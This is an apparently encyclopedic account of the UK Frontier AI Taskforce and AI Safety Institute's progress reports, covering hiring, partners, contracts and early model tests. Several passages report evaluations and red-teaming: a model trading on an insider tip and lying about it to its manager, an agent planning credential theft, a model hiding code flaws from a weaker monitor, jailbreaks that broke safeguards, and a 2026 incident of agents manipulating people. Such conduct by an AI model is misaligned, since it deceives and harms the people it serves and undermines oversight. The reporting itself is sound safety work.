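# The progress reports of the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024

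## Where the four reports came from and what form they took

In 2023 the British government set up a small team to test the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it calls "frontier AI". The team began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute that November, and has been the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote four numbered progress reports on its work between September 2023 and May 2024. They cover hiring, partner organisations, the design of tests and efforts to get access to AI companies' models before release. Each takes a few minutes to read. Hogarth was reporting on a body he led, so it helps to know who he was writing for and who else could check his claims.

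### The £100 million taskforce

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. On 18 June it announced Ian Hogarth's appointment as chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and promised it the same "agility and delegated authority" so that it could make decisions quickly. Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister and to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministry, DSIT, housed the Taskforce.

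Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, compared the £100 million with the roughly £7 billion a year that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has to spend. He said he was "a little nervous about all this attention on quite a small investment". He was speaking at a House of Lords hearing on 12 September 2023, where Hogarth also appeared. The transcript is published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

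Ministers gave the Taskforce a wider job than its progress reports suggest. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, it was to develop safety research, strengthen the country's own AI capability and find uses for frontier models in public services. According to the same statement, its name was changed on 7 September to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. Hogarth's reports cover that role and barely mention national capability or public services. At the Lords hearing, Baroness Harding asked whether the Taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities. "No, not at all," Hogarth answered. He called it "a sequencing challenge", with national security risks coming first and other work being done in parallel as capacity grew. Within two months, the government had split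 off the work on national capability and public services.

### Four reports in under nine months

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on the day it took its new name. Its second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) came out two days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first international summit on AI safety. The other two, Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) and the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), were published after the Taskforce became the institute.

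| Report | Date | Issuing body | Place of publication | Main announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | GOV.UK | New name; advisory board of seven; Yarin Gal as research director; first partner organisations |
| Second | 30 October 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | GOV.UK | Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury join; 11 partners; support for the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol; demonstrations for the Bletchley summit |
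| Third | 5 February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | GOV.UK | Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield as research directors; start of pre-deployment testing; principles for an international scientific report on AI safety |
| Fourth | 20 May 2024 | AI Safety Institute | aisi.gov.uk | First technical blog post on test results; the testing software Inspect, free for anyone to use; San Francisco office; partnership with Canada; interim international scientific report |

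The intervals between reports grew from under 8 weeks to 14 and then 15. The dates fit the timing of summits better than a regular timetable. Hogarth used the first report, eight weeks before the Bletchley summit, to call for more experts, and the second to preview what his team would show there. (The second report says the summit is "in just a week's time", so part of it was probably written some days before publication.) The fourth appeared in the week of the follow-up summit in Seoul. Only the third was not published near a summit, though Hogarth included a section on preparations for Seoul.

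"Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors," Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, and this comparison explains much of the reports' form. A founder writing to investors usually leads with a headline number, names the new hires and partners, and then asks for help. Hogarth did all of this, and even included a "core KPI" (key performance indicator), the research team's combined years of experience. Investors also expect to hear what the company has spent, but none of the four reports gives a figure for the Taskforce or the institute.

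Hogarth also counted the Taskforce's age from his own arrival in June 2023, a flattering choice that made it 11 weeks old at the first report and 18 at the second. Counting from the April funding announcement would add about two months. Starting in June is fair for judging his own performance, but less fair for judging how fast the government moved.

Hogarth probably most wanted to reach AI researchers. Every report advertises jobs. In the first, Hogarth asked researchers to apply and invited outside organisations to become partners. The second has an expression-of-interest form and links to vacancies for senior research and software engineers. Hogarth called it a "blog" and recommended a new colleague's doctoral thesis to readers. In the third, he addressed "a researcher reading this" directly and listed openings that included a head of engineering. The fourth ends with roles in London and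 a promise of more in San Francisco.

Hogarth was using the reports to recruit and had little reason to dwell on what was going badly, so the absence of setbacks from the series is very weak evidence that there were none. In the third report, he mentioned two departures from the team and thanked both people. In the fourth, for the AI Safety Institute, he left it to the reader "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

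### An "Independent report" from inside a ministry

GOV.UK, the government's website, labels each of the first three reports "Independent report". The label is odd because Hogarth chaired the body he was describing, and the background note at the end of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report describes that body as "functionally a part of" DSIT.

The label has some justification. Hogarth came from outside government, took no salary and wrote in the first person, with jokes, and he was not setting out government policy. Ministers did that in a formal paper presented to Parliament in November 2023. But the Taskforce was concerned with independence from AI companies. Hogarth argued in the first report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". The progress reports fall short of that standard because the Taskforce was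 assessing its own work. The fourth report does not carry the label. It appeared on the institute's new website, which Hogarth introduced as the home for its job adverts and blog posts.

The same background note lists the checks on the Taskforce, and progress reports are not among them. DSIT's Permanent Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, was the Accounting Officer, the official who answers to Parliament for how a department spends its money. DSIT ministers were also accountable to Parliament. The Taskforce's spending would appear in the department's annual report and accounts, under the same Treasury controls as the rest of its budget. DSIT's usual conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving government applied to every appointment.

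The Taskforce therefore had two reporting lines. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, while the civil servants worked under a Senior Responsible Officer in DSIT who, according to the ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, reported to the Permanent Secretary. In June, ministers had talked of delegated authority on the Vaccine Taskforce model, but by September the official description was of a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Hogarth may well have had more freedom in practice than an ordinary official, since the Prime Minister listened to him, but formally the money went through the normal channels.

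Questioning at the Lords hearing, five days after the first report, drew out details missing from that self-written update. Hogarth had presented the advisory board as a bridge between AI research and national security. Baroness Harding pointed out that it had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience, said more members would follow, and offered Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, as someone with a different point of view. Harding also asked how he would spend the £100 million, and he said primarily on recruiting AI researchers. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, asked what the public would get for it. Hogarth said he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw some tangible benefit in daily life. He used neither measure in the progress reports, where he judged success mainly by the experience of his staff.

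Stowell then raised Hogarth's investments. Hogarth had been an active investor in AI companies, and the UK government had said in June that he had agreed to measures including selling his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them, with effect from the start of his role. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that he and Sarah Munby, the Permanent Secretary, had gone through every investment he had ever made and decided what to do about each one in the Taskforce's scope. He called it "definite lunacy, in some ways" to take an unpaid job and then give up valuable shares. Stowell suggested that DSIT publish the steps taken, to protect him. Hogarth welcomed the idea but gave the handling of the sales as a reason for "waiting until it is all done", which suggests that some were still unfinished nearly three months into the job. On this subject,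 the first report has only the general sentence about departmental policy.

### From Taskforce to institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October 2023, four days before the second report. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that ministers presented to Parliament in November, set out the details. The Taskforce became the institute on the day of publication. Its research team formed the core of the new body, Hogarth stayed on as chair and the advisory board carried over. The institute took over safety research and evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do and how well its protections hold, while the search for public-sector uses of AI and the work on British AI capability remained in DSIT as policy functions. The institute's remit therefore matched what Hogarth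 had already been reporting on.

The government gave the institute three functions:

- **Evaluating advanced AI systems.** This meant testing for capabilities that could help someone do harm, for effects on society, for weaknesses in a system's security and protections, and for abilities that might let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.
- **Foundational safety research.** The government doubted that tests alone could capture every risk. It wanted the institute to build tools for governing AI, improve the science of evaluation and take up promising lines of research that companies and universities were neglecting.
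- **Exchanging information.** The institute would set up voluntary channels between governments, companies, academics and the public. Competition law and worries about intellectual property can stop rival companies from sharing what they know about risks, and the government thought the institute might act as a trusted go-between.

The government also limited the institute's role. The institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and was not responsible for decisions about release. It could test a model and warn people about it, but ministers and the companies decided whether to act on the warning.

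### After the fourth report

There seems to have been no fifth numbered report. The institute's next general account of its work, in November 2024, was *Our First Year*, by its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung. Ilott had led the Taskforce's civil servants since 2023. Ilott and Leung kept parts of Hogarth's style, including the phrase "start-up in government" and a closing invitation to apply for jobs, but were more careful about what the work could prove. They warned that the institute's tests were not "government safety certificates" and that some results were too sensitive to publish.

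Ilott and Leung also welcomed a government plan to establish the institute in law, calling it a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work. That wording is awkward beside the label on the first three progress reports. Two years later, in November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still could not legally compel companies to share their models.

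The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its later director Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the new name reflected "a clearer, more focused remit". By then the institute was publishing separately the kinds of news that Hogarth had combined in one text. Beaumont's review, published in December 2025, is the closest to a progress report and lists ten achievements and no setbacks. The test results went into the first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which was published the week before and drew on two years of testing. Hogarth had already begun to separate this material in the fourth report, where he gave the test findings a few lines and left the rest to a technical blog post.

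In 2026 the institute published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during one of its own cybersecurity tests. The Hogarth series has no comparable report. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) links to the report, dates the incident to July and describes it as an Anthropic case of AI agents "socially engineering humans", meaning manipulating people.

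The institute also began to address the Prime Minister in public. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office released a four-page letter, dated the day before, from the AI Security Institute (2026) to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham reported its conclusion to a committee of MPs on the day of its release. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he told them that the institute believed, without being certain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quoted the letter's statement that current safety techniques "have significant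 limitations". Hogarth had also reported to a Prime Minister, but the reports he published were mostly for people he hoped to hire.

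## Hiring and the count of years of experience

Hogarth measured his progress in hiring by adding up the years that each member of the research team had spent working on frontier AI. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, the total started at 3 years, all of them Nitarshan Rajkumar's. Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join DSIT in April 2023, and in June he was the only frontier AI researcher Hogarth found in the department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later, the total was over 50 years.

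Hogarth introduced the figure by quoting Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". A count of experienced people is a fairly direct response to Schmidt, but it doesn't show whether they will succeed.

### From 3 years to 168

| Date | Years of experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
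| September 2023 | over 50 | not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | not given |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | not given | over 30 |

The team's total experience grew about seventeenfold in the first 11 weeks, threefold in the next seven, and by 12% between November and January. The first multiple is so large mainly because the starting figure was tiny. The team added about 47 years of experience, then 100, then 18, so hiring was fastest just before the Bletchley summit and slowed sharply after it.

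Even the increase of 18 years may overstate the winter's hiring. A team of about 20 people gains five years of experience every three months without hiring anybody, so if Hogarth's staff recalculated everyone's total in January, over a quarter of the increase came from the passage of time. But 18 is a net figure, and two experienced people left in the same period. It is also unclear whether Hogarth had already counted the two senior researchers he announced as "joining" in February.

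He changed his account of the measure over time. In September he put it only conditionally, writing "If this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI". In October, in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, he wrote that "we said we would hold ourselves accountable for progress" by tracking the total, but the September text contains no such promise. By February he was calling the total the "core KPI", and in May he left it out without comment and gave only a headcount.

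Hogarth probably hadn't left out the total years of experience to hide a bad result. Dividing 168 years by the 23 researchers in February gives about 7 years each, if both figures cover the same people. At that average, a team of 30 would have had about 220 years of experience, a rise of about 30% and a larger increase than in the previous quarter. By then he also had software and test results to announce, and may have lost interest in the number.

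The starting point is also a little odd. In the AI Safety Institute's fourth report, Hogarth described Rajkumar as the Secretary of State's AI policy adviser. Rajkumar was a trained researcher, but his job was to advise a minister, not to test models. The team Hogarth was hired to build really started from zero, so its growth can't be expressed as a multiple.

### What the number leaves out

Counting years of experience was reasonable for the first few months. A new organisation has no results, so it can only report its inputs, and the government lacked expertise. A plain headcount would also have given a new graduate the same weight as someone who had run a team at Google DeepMind.

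Years of experience are not a good guide to expertise. Geoffrey Irving, the best-known researcher to join, had 8 years in machine learning according to Hogarth, barely above the team's average. Rajkumar had 3. By this measure, three people with Rajkumar's experience would count for more than Irving. Hogarth plainly did not judge hires this way, since he gave Irving several paragraphs and the KPI one sentence.

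Hogarth never defined "frontier AI experience". An average of 7 years in early 2024 goes back to early 2017, before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Much of the total must therefore be older or broader machine learning research. That work is relevant, but a reader could easily take "168 years of frontier AI experience" to mean something narrower. It is also unclear how Hogarth would have counted a neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind, or a specialist in AI governance.

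Part-time staff also complicate the count. Yarin Gal, the first research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new ways to govern technology, were on loan from their employer. Hogarth did not explain whether someone working two days a week counted in full. In October he specified that DSIT's only researcher in June had been "full time", so the comparison is uneven if the later totals count part-timers in full.

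The KPI also doesn't measure output. A team with 168 years of experience might produce excellent tests or none, and a manager hiring to raise the KPI would prefer a mediocre researcher with 15 years of experience to a brilliant one with four.

### Targets

In September 2023 Hogarth planned to scale up the team "by another order of magnitude". He set no date and did not specify whether he meant headcount or total years of experience. If he meant years, the target was about 500, and the last total he published was a third of that. A headcount target is harder to check because he did not say how many researchers the team had that autumn. If they averaged 7 years of experience each, the team's 50 years would mean about seven researchers and a target of about 70. The institute has since passed 70, though it took far longer than 11 weeks.

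Hogarth's February 2024 target was much easier to check. He had 23 technical researchers and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By 20 May he had over 30. At that rate, about seven more every 15 weeks, the team would have reached roughly 45 by the end of December, a little short of the target. The San Francisco office he was opening might have closed the gap. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute planned to start there with a research director and a team of technical staff. The article put the London staff at just over 30, but this looks like Hogarth's count of technical researchers, which would exclude the civil servants who ran the organisation.

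It is unclear whether the institute met the target on time. With the deadline weeks away, Ilott and Leung reported in their anniversary post that the institute had evaluated 16 models, but gave no staff numbers, and there appears to be no published headcount for December 2024. A firm official figure comes much later. In the annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) put the institute at over 100 technical staff. The institute therefore passed 60 at some point, and went well beyond it. (The category may have widened, as "technical staff" could take in people whom Hogarth would not have called researchers.)

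### Who joined and who left

Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, was one of two academics in the first announcement. The other was David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Krueger joined to help plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit.

Hogarth recruited Oliver Ilott from Downing Street, where he had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Ilott had previously run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth admired his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project. Ilott's experience presumably did not count toward the KPI, but researchers new to Whitehall needed someone who knew how to hire people and buy things there.

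Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury joined in October. Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, and she became the institute's chief technology officer the following spring. Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, had helped to organise a large public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where visitors tried to make AI models misbehave.

Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield joined as research directors in February 2024. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was known for "debate", a proposal for supervising very capable AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit told him he might hire some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, led research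 on AI's effects on society.

A few lines after welcoming the new arrivals, Hogarth announced that Krueger and Chowdhury were leaving, which he presented as part of an effort to "consolidate and strengthen the team" after the summit. The description is fair for Krueger. Hogarth had tied Krueger's role to the run-up to Bletchley from the start, and Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy after six months.

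Chowdhury's departure is harder to explain as consolidation, because Hogarth had announced her arrival only 14 weeks earlier. He wrote that they would find other ways of working together, "in part" so that she could concentrate on other projects, and gave no other reason. He also recalled announcing her as a research director in October, but his October report does not give her that title. Her departure may have been a friendly change of plan, but two of the four outside experts Hogarth had named as research recruits in 2023 had left by early February. The KPI rose from 150 to 168, so readers who followed only that figure would not have seen the departures.

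### Pay and the recruitment rules

Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. Pay in the industry had "ballooned", and companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. He said, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." He offered recruits a place in the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate frontier models, and promised them the access and computing power they would have at a leading company. AI researchers had also been urging their contacts to join, which Hogarth learned only on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area.

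The pitch seems to have worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute had effectively brought top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. They cite an article by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government recruitment and had helped the institute to hire, so it is not very independent evidence. The growth to over 100 technical staff is better evidence that enough people accepted jobs there.

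The institute's mission helped it recruit, but so did an exemption from the normal hiring rules. The law normally requires civil servants to be hired through fair and open competition, which is slow. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute told the Commission in 2024 that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The law lets the Commission exempt appointments where the needs of the Civil Service justify it, and DSIT argued that the work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

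The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let a department agree the conditions in advance and then appoint several people without naming them first or asking permission each time. The institute had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had appointed. After the pilot went well, the Commission raised DSIT's allowance, and it has since offered the approach to other organisations. The institute only approached the Commission in 2024, so class approvals cannot explain the burst of hiring before Bletchley.

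The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which covers about half a year, lists 15 of these appointments at the institute. They include the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer and several software and research engineers. The true number may be higher, because the Commission leaves out junior posts and names withheld for confidentiality.

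Pay Band 2 is the level of a director in the Senior Civil Service, two steps below a permanent secretary. The Commission applies the label by grade or by salary, and a software engineer is unlikely to have a director's grade, so the institute was probably paying some engineers director-level salaries. Leading AI companies can offer much more, but Hogarth's line about compensation understates how much the government eventually paid.

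All 15 appointments were temporary and lasted 24 months. This suits researchers who want to work in public service for a while without making a career of it. But the department has to replace or re-engage them every two years, which is an awkward basis for "state capacity" if that means capacity the state keeps.

### Size, money and leadership in 2026

The institute had about 200 staff in mid-2026, over 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, a Civil Service job advert. In November the AI Security Institute's page listed its funding as £66 million per financial year. That is about £330,000 per member of staff, so much of it presumably goes on things other than salaries, such as computing and outside contracts. The Taskforce began with a total commitment of £100 million.

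Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest an additional £120 million in the institute. The article does not say over what period the money would be spent. It would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but increase it by less than half if spread over four.

The leadership has changed a great deal. The institute's page no longer lists Gal or Irving among its leaders. Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the Prime Minister on AI, is now Director, and Nate Burnikell, who has worked there since it began, is chief strategy officer. Hogarth is still chair, and Summerfield is still a research director, alongside Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind.

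Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ilott has moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, where he will run a new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This is a different body from the one Hogarth chaired.

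Burnham's government decided in July 2026 to break up DSIT, and responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, according to the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, asked for reassurance that the institute would not lose momentum, Computer Weekly reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. He expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". In November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

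## Partners, research programme and first test results

In September 2023 Hogarth had a small team and eight weeks to prepare for the Bletchley summit, so he brought in outside organisations to do much of the early research. He called them partners and, for a while, reported their number as a sign of progress.

### Who the partners were

In September 2023, in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, Hogarth announced four partnerships. He also mentioned that his team would be working with Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and the think tank RAND. In October he gave the total as 11, including these two, so the number had risen from six rather than four. In February 2024 he gave it as "over 20".

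Four days after the third report, the AI Safety Institute (2024) gave the exact February figure, 22, in a paper on its approach to evaluations. Hogarth named only Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse among the newcomers. He never gave the names or tasks of about eight other partners.

| Partner | Announced | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | September 2023 | Autonomous replication: whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running |
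| Trail of Bits | September 2023 | Cybersecurity risks |
| Collective Intelligence Project | September 2023 | Tests of effects on society |
| Gryphon Scientific | October 2023 | Biosecurity: how far language models could speed up work in the life sciences |
| Faculty | October 2023 | How much a model could help a novice to do harm |
| Apollo Research | October 2023 | Deceptive behaviour and loss of human control |

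"Partner" covered very different arrangements. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to the Taskforce. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was to connect the Taskforce with other scientists before the summit. Others were paid suppliers. Dean (2023) described the arrangements with Faculty, Gryphon and the British firm Advai as "new contracts" in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*.

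Some of these contracts were large. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services*, a procurement notice, lists one Faculty contract at £487,325 before VAT. DSIT (2024) awarded Faculty another £1,054,475, without competition, for three months' work on topics that included jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to one person). DSIT (2024) also hired Gryphon for eight weeks from January, then extended the work to 12 weeks and raised the price in proportion, to about £392,000. The three contracts total roughly £1.9 million. Hogarth's count of partners gave a million-pound contract the same weight as a loan of two people, so it is a poor measure of how much help he was getting.

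Hogarth dropped the count of partners in May 2024 and listed agreements with governments instead. None of the partners he had named was a leading developer of frontier models. The institute has since used the word "partner" even more broadly. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's dated list of its posts, includes a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a new one with Microsoft in May 2026. These partnerships may well improve the institute's tests, but Hogarth originally argued for the Taskforce on the grounds that a neutral third party should do the testing.

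### The Bletchley demonstrations

At the summit, the team gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, Hogarth had predicted "the most compelling and nuanced presentations of frontier AI risks" by any government so far. The AI Safety Institute described the demonstrations more modestly in February, saying they were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, not to present "robust evaluations research".

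To study misuse, experts at Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into separate tasks and scored language models against expert performance on each. They concluded that a model might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but they relied on their own judgement and did not measure how novices would have done without a model. The institute compared models with web search and found that the models usually gave about the same information, occasionally coached users in a way that a search engine could not, and were wrong often enough that they might worsen a novice's performance.

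The evidence on safeguards was stronger. Working with Faculty, the team broke one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, and some harmful requests did not trigger the safeguards.

To test for societal harm, the team invented profiles of teenagers and asked a model for career advice. If a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time. If the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomacy 13% of the time and becoming a historian 74% of the time. This is a good test because someone who took the biased advice could plausibly earn less.

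Three partners supplied the material on loss of control:

- **METR** told an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of actions, to steal a student volunteer's login details. It planned the attack, researched the student and drafted an email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website.
- **Apollo Research** put a model in charge of a fictional company's investments and gave it an insider tip. It traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently denied having had the information when its manager asked.
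- **Redwood Research** had a strong model hide flaws in computer code and a weaker one look for them. The weaker model missed around half.

All three were small or artificial. Apollo's was a single scenario, and the institute warned against using it to infer how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

The institute published no separate account of the session on unpredictable progress. The closest thing is an in-house analysis from the misuse work, in which language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

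### Four areas to test

By February 2024 the demonstrations had become a testing programme. Hogarth listed four areas: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. These were close to the areas the government had set out for the institute in November 2023. The team would start its work on misuse with chemical and biological capabilities and cyber-attacks. Its work on societal impacts would include studying what people use AI for, and for autonomous systems it would test whether a model could build more powerful models.

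Safeguards, previously part of the misuse demonstration, now had their own area. Unpredictable progress was no longer on the list, which makes sense because detecting it requires repeating the same tests over several years rather than testing one model once.

The AI Safety Institute said it had chosen areas where the risks were "significant and plausible" and where it or a partner had the skills. The second condition is reasonable for a new organisation, but it means the programme partly reflected who was available. The Institute used automated question sets, manual probing of models by experts, tests of AI agents, and "human uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with a model to what they can do with existing tools such as web search.

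Some of this research needed a lot of computing power. In September 2023, 10DS, the data science team at Downing Street, was helping the Taskforce get it. In October, Hogarth announced that the Taskforce had supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised AI chips. He wanted to close the "compute divide" between companies and public researchers.

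Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that these steps "fundamentally change the kind of projects researchers can take on", although Isambard-AI did not yet exist. A government needs a supercomputer to retrain models or run large experiments on their inner workings, but not to put questions to a company's model, which runs on the company's own computers. Isambard-AI therefore mattered more for the institute's foundational research than for its first published tests.

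### The first published tests

In the fourth report, written for the AI Safety Institute, Hogarth announced three "products": government safety testing, the Inspect software and an international survey of the science of AI risk. The Institute published the test results the same day in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*.

In April 2024, the institute tested five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow to conceal their identities. Depending on the test, it recorded whether a model complied with a harmful request, answered correctly or completed a task. Another language model did much of the marking, and people checked a sample.

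The institute tested the models' cyber skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text by, for example, writing a script or querying a server. It used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 that it had commissioned privately. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in any of three attempts. The best models solved over half of the high-school set but made little progress on the university set. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so they had probably not just memorised published solutions.

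The models answered over 600 private chemistry and biology questions and were compared with human experts, who had web search and up to an hour per question. Most models did about as well as the experts, Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave more incomplete answers.

The comparison with human experts was small, with only two answering the basic biology questions and three answering those on advanced chemistry. The automated marker almost never passed an answer that humans had failed, but its marks often differed from theirs on which answers were partly correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the marker's agreement with humans was 0.52, while humans' agreement with each other was 0.8. The finding about Yellow depends on the partly correct category, so it is one of the weaker results.

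The institute tested some models as agents, giving them tools for running code and editing files and setting them tasks graded by how long a human expert would need. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and none that would take more than four hours. They often made sensible plans but then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes.

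**Safeguards.** Without any attack, most models refused most harmful requests, although Green complied with up to 28% of the requests in the institute's private set. The institute designed one simple attack for each model. With five attempts per question, all four models in the published results complied at least once on almost every question. The institute did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, but it found that the attacks caused little loss of accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, and inferred that harmful answers might be accurate too.

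The post does not cover societal impacts, the remaining area on Hogarth's February list, and he gave no reason. The institute may have had nothing ready, since studies of how AI affects people take longer to run than question sets and the professor leading them had only just joined. According to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*, Hogarth said that the published results were "only a small portion" of the approach the institute was developing.

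### How the results have aged

The April 2024 test results are now out of date, because the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and the institute's posts from 2026 give much higher figures.

| Area | April 2024 | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Over half of high-school challenges solved, few at university level | Apprentice-level tasks: under 9% in late 2023, 50% in 2025. First expert-level task completed in 2025 |
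| Chemistry and biology | Most models level with experts | Up to 60% above the expert score in biology by 2025 |
| Agents | 20–40% of tasks under an hour, none over four hours | Software tasks of an hour or more: under 5% in late 2023, over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Safeguards | Simple attacks worked on almost every question | Jailbreaks found for every system tested, but some now take hours of expert work |

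The institute changed its tests over the period, so the two columns are not directly comparable. In biology, the experts scored only 38% on the newer questions, so a model scoring 60% higher than they did would get about 61% and still make many errors.

The evidence on practical help is more worrying than the question scores. The AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for people with a frontier model than for people with only the internet. The Bletchley work did not include this kind of direct comparison.

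Safeguards have improved unevenly. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one system to answer requests about biological misuse, and over seven hours to do the same with another released six months later. Basic, widely known attacks still worked on other systems. The AI Security Institute now also publishes on societal impacts. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third of whom had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year.

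Even the 2025 cyber results are out of date. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models still struggled with simulated attacks involving many steps. By the following spring, it reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one from start to finish. The institute had estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and in May 2026 it reported that the doubling had sped up.

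### Inspect and the scientific report

Inspect is a software library for running tests like these. A researcher supplies the questions or tasks. Inspect passes them to a model, provides any tools the test requires, manages multi-turn conversations and scores the results, using a second model to mark them if necessary. The institute used Inspect for the April 2024 tests and released it free that month, several weeks before Hogarth presented it as a product.

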